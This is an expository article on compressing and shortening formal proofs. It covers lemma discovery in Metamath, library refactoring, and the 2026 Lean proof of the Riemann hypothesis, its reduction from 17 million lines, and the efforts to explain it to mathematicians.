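The test used 17 theorems, including Peirce's law and Russell's paradox. Expanding their proofs completely removed every lemma that people had introduced and left trees with 5 × 10²² links in total. The program compressed these trees to 534 rules. Of the formulas that the rules prove, 34%, or roughly 180, were already theorems in Metamath, not counting the original 17.

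This is a substantial overlap for a method that uses only the shape of proofs. But Metamath contains many short facts about logic, so any method that produces simple lemmas would probably match some of them. A version without blanks matched 21% of the time. The program also found only about 150 of the 673 lemmas that Metamath uses to prove these 17 theorems, and its grammar was about 30% larger than the human one.

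### Lemmas that help a prover

Rediscovering known theorems shows that a program's lemmas resemble human ones. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, tested whether they are useful, with a benchmark of 1,374 Metamath theorems about "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The method works as follows:

1. Generate many proofs from three axioms, with no particular theorem as the goal.
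2. Store the proofs together, keeping one copy of each repeated part.
3. Rank the repeated parts by how much they save.
4. Work out the most general statement that each part proves, and drop any that are special cases of others.
5. Give the highest-ranked statements to a theorem prover as extra axioms.

Simple enumeration had found proofs of 554 theorems. With these lemmas, the same system proved another 143. The lemmas came almost entirely from proofs of the easier theorems, but they also helped prove harder ones. Another technique, which builds proofs from more flexible templates, brought the total to 734.

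The lemmas also helped provers that had played no part in finding them. Each prover had an hour per theorem:

| Lemmas supplied | Vampire | E | Prover9 | leanCoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 906 | 289 | 90 |
| 100 | 1,290 | 893 | 353 | 527 |
| 1,000 | 1,179 | 999 | 438 | 607 |
| 12,000 | 1,064 | 935 | 297 | 609 |

Giving Vampire, one of the strongest provers, only 100 lemmas raised the share of theorems it proved from 74% to 94%. At most 62 of the 267 additional theorems could have been special cases of those lemmas, so Vampire must have used the lemmas to prove other theorems too. The sets of 1,000 and 12,000 lemmas came from the same ranked list, while the set of 100 came from a different collection of proofs. Three of the four provers did worse with 12,000 lemmas than with 1,000. Extra lemmas can make the search harder, even for a machine, because each one adds more options.

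Wernhard also tested whether ranking lemmas by savings mattered. When the method ranked them mainly by how short their statements were, it proved 94 additional theorems instead of 143. But simplicity was better than savings for finding statements that people had thought worth recording. Ranking statements by nesting depth, least deeply nested first, put more benchmark theorems near the top of the list, and this advantage lasted for about the first 64 to 128 entries. The lemmas that help a prover most therefore differ somewhat from the ones people choose to write down.

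### Patterns that mean little to a reader

Wernhard and Zombori also compressed the proofs that people had already organised, one topic at a time. Some of the lemmas that saved the most were bookkeeping:

| Topic | Lemma | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Real and complex functions | Whatever else is true, a number in an open interval is a real number | 2,209 |
| Real and complex functions | Whatever else is true, 2 is a real number | 649 |
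| Elementary number theory | Whatever else is true, 2 is a natural number | 377 |

These lemmas greatly shorten a formal proof because it would otherwise have to repeat the same steps thousands of times. A mathematician reading an ordinary proof would skip those steps, so naming them wouldn't make the proof any easier to understand.

Across 17 topics, the new lemmas made the database 7% smaller but increased its entries from 26,720 to 37,482. A reader would have to learn 40% more lemmas to read proofs that are only slightly shorter. The description-length objective includes the number of symbols in a definition, but not the effort of learning it, remembering it and recognising when it applies. A higher fixed penalty per definition would remove many of these lemmas, but nobody has measured how large the penalty should be for human readers.

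People also keep lemmas that fail the compression objective. In the main part of Metamath, 12% of the theorems used in later proofs make the database longer, and another 10% save nothing. Wernhard and Zombori suggest that some of the theorems that save nothing break up long proofs. Others may be there because the statement is interesting in itself, regardless of how often it is used.

### Lemmas, definitions and readable code

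A new lemma may be easier for readers to understand than a new definition. In 2010 Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban shortened machine proofs by inventing definitions for repeated parts of formulas, but found that the definitions rarely interested mathematicians and took a lot of effort to learn. Wernhard and Zombori report that compressing the structure of proofs tends to produce interesting lemmas. A likely reason is that a lemma states a fact in familiar terms, whereas a definition introduces a term that readers must learn before reading anything that uses it.

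However, their evidence is the 34% overlap with Metamath and their own judgement that some of the lemmas were convincing. Nobody has produced both lemmas and definitions from the same proofs and asked readers to use each. Lemmas can't always replace definitions. A resolution proof can reuse any clause already derived, but the pigeonhole principle has no short resolution proof without Cook's definitions.

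Changing how length is measured can also make libraries more readable. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the shortest program is often unreadable, as in Perl golf, where people compete to write the shortest program for a task. Their system, Librarian, therefore measures length by how well a language model predicts the code. A symbol to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. Conventional code can be short by this measure even when it has more characters, so minimising this length favours code that looks familiar.

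Librarian uses a language model to generate eight ways of rewriting a few programs with a shared library. It discards any that pass fewer tests than the originals and keeps the one with the lowest description length. On solutions to programming-contest problems, this reduced description length by 47% and the number of symbols by 34%. But 38% of the library functions were used only once. By the formula for proofs, a function used once saves nothing, though it might still help a reader by naming a block of code.

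These figures don't show whether people find the code easier to use. Researchers could test this by giving programmers a learned library and seeing whether they solve new problems faster or with fewer mistakes, as DreamCoder did with its own library.

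## The Riemann hypothesis: from 17 million lines to a readable proof

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as more than 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later there was a version with about 76,000 lines of code. Whether a shorter proof is also more readable became a practical question, and mathematicians are still trying to turn the argument into something they can read.

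The Riemann zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann hypothesised in 1859 that all these other points have real part ½.

The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

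### A certificate without a paper

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November with a four-page note but no mathematical paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. That is about seven times the size of Mathlib, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, and only one of the files contains comments.

A person can trust this proof after reading very little of it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map, shows that two files contain the whole claim. One defines the statements, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. Software can check the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems assume no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also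 reports running the files through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, and through kernels that other people wrote independently.

One of those kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that such a checker became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. The kernel accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof in three minutes and 15 seconds. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

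Alpöge doesn't yet follow every part of the proof himself. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and warned that his account of them "might make zero sense". He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Estimates based on that figure are unfounded, including ITHome's suggestion that a human-readable proof might take fewer than 1,300 pages.

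### Three stages

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages:

1. Arithmetic. Add up the primes and their powers with suitable weights, and subtract the total one would expect. For any small ε above zero, the proof constructs combinations of these differences that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every x from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
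2. Analysis. A zero with real part β adds a wave to the difference, and the height of the wave grows roughly like x^β. If β were more than ½, the wave would eventually break the bound from stage 1.
3. Reflection. If s is a zero with real part between 0 and 1, so is 1 − s. A zero to the left of ½ would therefore have a partner to the right, which stage 2 has excluded.

Suppose there were a zero with real part 0.6, and take ε = 0.001. At x = 10¹², the bound is about 1.3 million, while the wave would be about 16 million high, leaving out constant factors. The gap widens as x grows. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, so it can't exist either. This example doesn't show how the proof detects one wave among all the others.

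Most of the difficulty is in stage 1. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points a set can have by building a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of them. For example, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 can vanish ten times at each of at most ten points. "Vanishing many times" is defined through calculus, and one can't differentiate a whole number.

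Alpöge's substitute was a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between highly symmetrical functions. Claude proposed the chain's length. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a passage in which Alpöge gives the length as √X for a sum over the primes up to X, and expects this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea of the proof is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number that can be divided by 2 ten times is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so showing that its size is also below 1,000 proves that it is zero.

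The explanation so far shows why the hypothesis follows from the bound, but not why the bound is true. The atlas separates these two parts exactly. Lean's kernel has checked the later stages separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption, so a mathematician can study them without working through the theta lifts.

### Why deleting unused code hardly helped

Programmers soon started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the original. ITHome reports that they used automatic tools to remove everything that the final theorems didn't refer to, directly or indirectly. The same idea works well for SAT proofs, but it cut the Riemann code by at most about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. One possible reason is that some Lean commands look up lemmas automatically, so deleting a lemma can break a proof that doesn't name it.

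Most of the code was in use, but that doesn't mean it was necessary to prove the theorem. Suppose one file converts a length from inches to centimetres and a later file converts it back. The final answer depends on both files, so a program that deletes only unused code will keep them, even though the conversions cancel out.

Some of the proof's length came from gaps in Lean's library. The rh-trim project found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. But if that percentage applies to lines, the final argument alone had more than a million lines, about ten times as many as the entire later compact version.

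Alpöge wasn't surprised that there was so much to remove. He described the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously" and had predicted in his announcement that people would simplify the argument massively, probably at once.

### Unfolding the proof and folding it up again

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted two new versions that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. ITHome gives their sizes:

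| Version | Files | Code only | Code and comments | All lines, including blank ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 792 | 76,000 | 95,000 | 113,000 |
| Readable | 801 | 300,000 | not given | 477,000 |

ITHome reports a 99.56% reduction, but this figure compares only the lines of code in the compact version with the original's 17.4 million lines, which probably include blank ones. Counting every line in both versions gives a reduction of 99.35%, so the original is still about 154 times as long.

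Sernau said he couldn't share much about the method but described the main idea. He unfolded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for places to simplify it, and then folded the result into definitions again. In the example about inches and centimetres, unfolding puts the two conversions next to each other, where they obviously cancel, while someone tidying one file at a time would never see them together.

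Wernhard and Zombori also expanded proofs before compressing them, but Sernau and Claude changed the mathematics as well. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about number systems built from roots of 1. They probably worked on one region at a time, since expanding the whole proof at once would probably have made it too long to handle.

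According to the project's description, Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, while people gave directions and suggestions. Nobody had to trust Claude's rewriting, because the statements at the top stayed the same and software could check everything below them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran these checks on the compact version and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six kernels accepted it and that its five theorems match the originals exactly. Being able to change anything that still passes the checks is a large advantage over shortening an ordinary written proof, where every cut might introduce a mistake that nobody notices.

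The compact version also compiles in one to two hours on a 12-core computer that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. A much shorter version may be possible. A commenter, jychang, said they had already rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol with a single agent on a $100 subscription. At the same rate, the whole proof would take 50,000 lines, though jychang may have counted lines differently.

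### Why the readable version is four times as long

The readable version has 4.2 times as many lines as the compact one, and comments explain little of the difference. It has 3.9 times as much code. Comments and blank lines make up 37% of the readable version and 33% of the compact one. The two have almost the same number of files, so the extra code is mostly in longer files. The average file has about 375 lines of code in the readable version and 96 in the compact one.

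The versions had different aims. Sernau and Claude wrote one to use as little code as possible, and gave the other a clearer structure, with guides for people who want to find their way around it. A small example shows how this could affect the length. To prove that n² + n is always even, a person might write three steps:

1. n² + n is n × (n + 1).
2. One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even.
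3. A product with an even factor is even.

A compact proof might be a single command that makes Lean search for a proof. Lean can verify the result, but the written proof doesn't show the reader why the theorem is true. The certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem saved space in a similar way, by leaving out refutations that a solver could find again.

Intermediate statements also add lines. A lemma that the proof uses only once fails the compression test, but it can help a reader see what the previous 50 lines achieved. The extra 224,000 lines of code may therefore save time for someone trying to learn the argument.

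Nobody has yet shown that they do. When the two versions appeared, no mathematician had read either in full, and no paper accompanied them. "Readable" describes Sernau and Claude's aim, and the test will be whether mathematicians can find and follow a particular step faster than in the compact version.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

Very long Lean proofs are common when AI systems write them. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it published in September 2026, has about 13 million lines. In 2025 Alex Gu and colleagues had already trained a language model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten such proofs. They had no collection of long proofs paired with good short ones, so they used Lean to judge the model's attempts:

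1. The model receives a correct proof and writes several shorter versions.
2. Lean checks each version, and the program discards any that fail.
3. The successful versions become training examples, so the model learns from its own best work. Reinforcement learning also rewards it for valid proofs that are shorter.
4. When people use the trained model, it shortens its best result again and again.

ProofOptimizer made the proofs it received much shorter:

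| Proofs | Reduction in length | Original length relative to the new one |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 87% | 7.7 times |
| PutnamBench, from a university competition | 57% | 2.3 times |
| Seed-Prover's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 49% | 2.0 times |

These reductions are far smaller than Sernau's, and they shrink as the problems get harder. That doesn't make ProofOptimizer a worse method, because the tasks and the starting material were different. ProofOptimizer works on the proof of one theorem at a time, while Sernau and Claude could redesign a whole library, including the definitions that linked its parts. Sernau and Claude also started with code that its own author had called garbage.

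Gu and colleagues wanted shorter proofs partly because people struggle to understand long ones, but they used length as a stand-in for readability. The other benefits they emphasised were for machines, as Lean checked the shorter proofs faster and new provers improved more when trained on them. A model trained to minimise length isn't rewarded for keeping intermediate statements that help readers, so it would tend to produce a proof closer to Sernau's compact version than to the readable one.

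Shortening a proof can also conflict with other practical goals. In 2026, Lu, Kong and colleagues introduced Lean Refactor, a system that lets users choose what to improve in a proof. They note that the shortest proof may take longer to compile, or may stop working when Lean's library changes. An AI-written proof that nobody understands is particularly hard to repair after such a change.

### Accounts for human readers

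Rubinstein has gone furthest in explaining the argument in the language of ordinary number theory, in two drafts written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. Both drafts treat only the zeta function. Leaving out the generalised hypothesis removes some notation without changing the main idea.

The second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound, called (M), on a weighted sum over prime powers, and from two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the repeating patterns of numbers that define the L-functions. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces (M) to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore see in classical terms what the Lean code must establish, but cannot yet follow how the code does it. The draft also works through the simplest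 case of the construction in full, using a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate, which may help someone learning the proof more than a survey of the whole would.

Root.cz reports that Rubinstein has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. The steps link the primes to elliptic curves, a type of cubic curve, and to theta functions. Two other projects aim to be complete. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published a 1,687-page exposition, and Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155 pages.

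AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. The lack of review matters more for an exposition than for the Lean code, because no kernel can check whether an English paragraph describes code correctly. A wrong description like the one in LILO's library could mislead a reader of a thousand-page exposition for days. Naskręcki's atlas reduces this risk by linking each step to the corresponding lines of Lean, so a reader who doubts a sentence can compare it with the machine-checked code.

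### What mathematicians understand so far

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the form of the release. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions from several news outlets. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the proof garbled and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing the result. Terence Tao was more patient, expecting the proof to take time to digest but noting that there was at least a human author to consult.

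Alpöge can explain how he chose the approach and why Stepanov's argument suggested it, which is more than anyone could have learned from the files in their first week. But he can't yet answer every question about the parts Claude added. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported on 2 December that James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was delighted that the problem had been solved but said that no human fully understood the proof. Maynard thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

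People value proofs of famous problems largely for their methods, and it is too early to say what this one will contribute. Understanding AI reported in November that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. Sernau's versions have since made it much shorter, and there is already one sign that the method is useful beyond the original problem. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems (totally real and CM fields). According to Root.cz, the new Lean code builds successfully but takes three results from the literature as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that these match the published theorems.

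Extending a proof to new cases is good evidence that a person or program understands how it works. Axiom Math specialises in using AI for mathematics, so the extension may be stronger evidence of what AI systems can do with the argument than of how well people understand it.

Mathematicians may also get a second proof to compare with this one. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of about 900 pages without using AI, and others are still working through it. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo considers it far from ready and knows of several problems in it. If those problems can be fixed, the draft might be easier to learn from despite its length, because Masullo could explain why each part is there.
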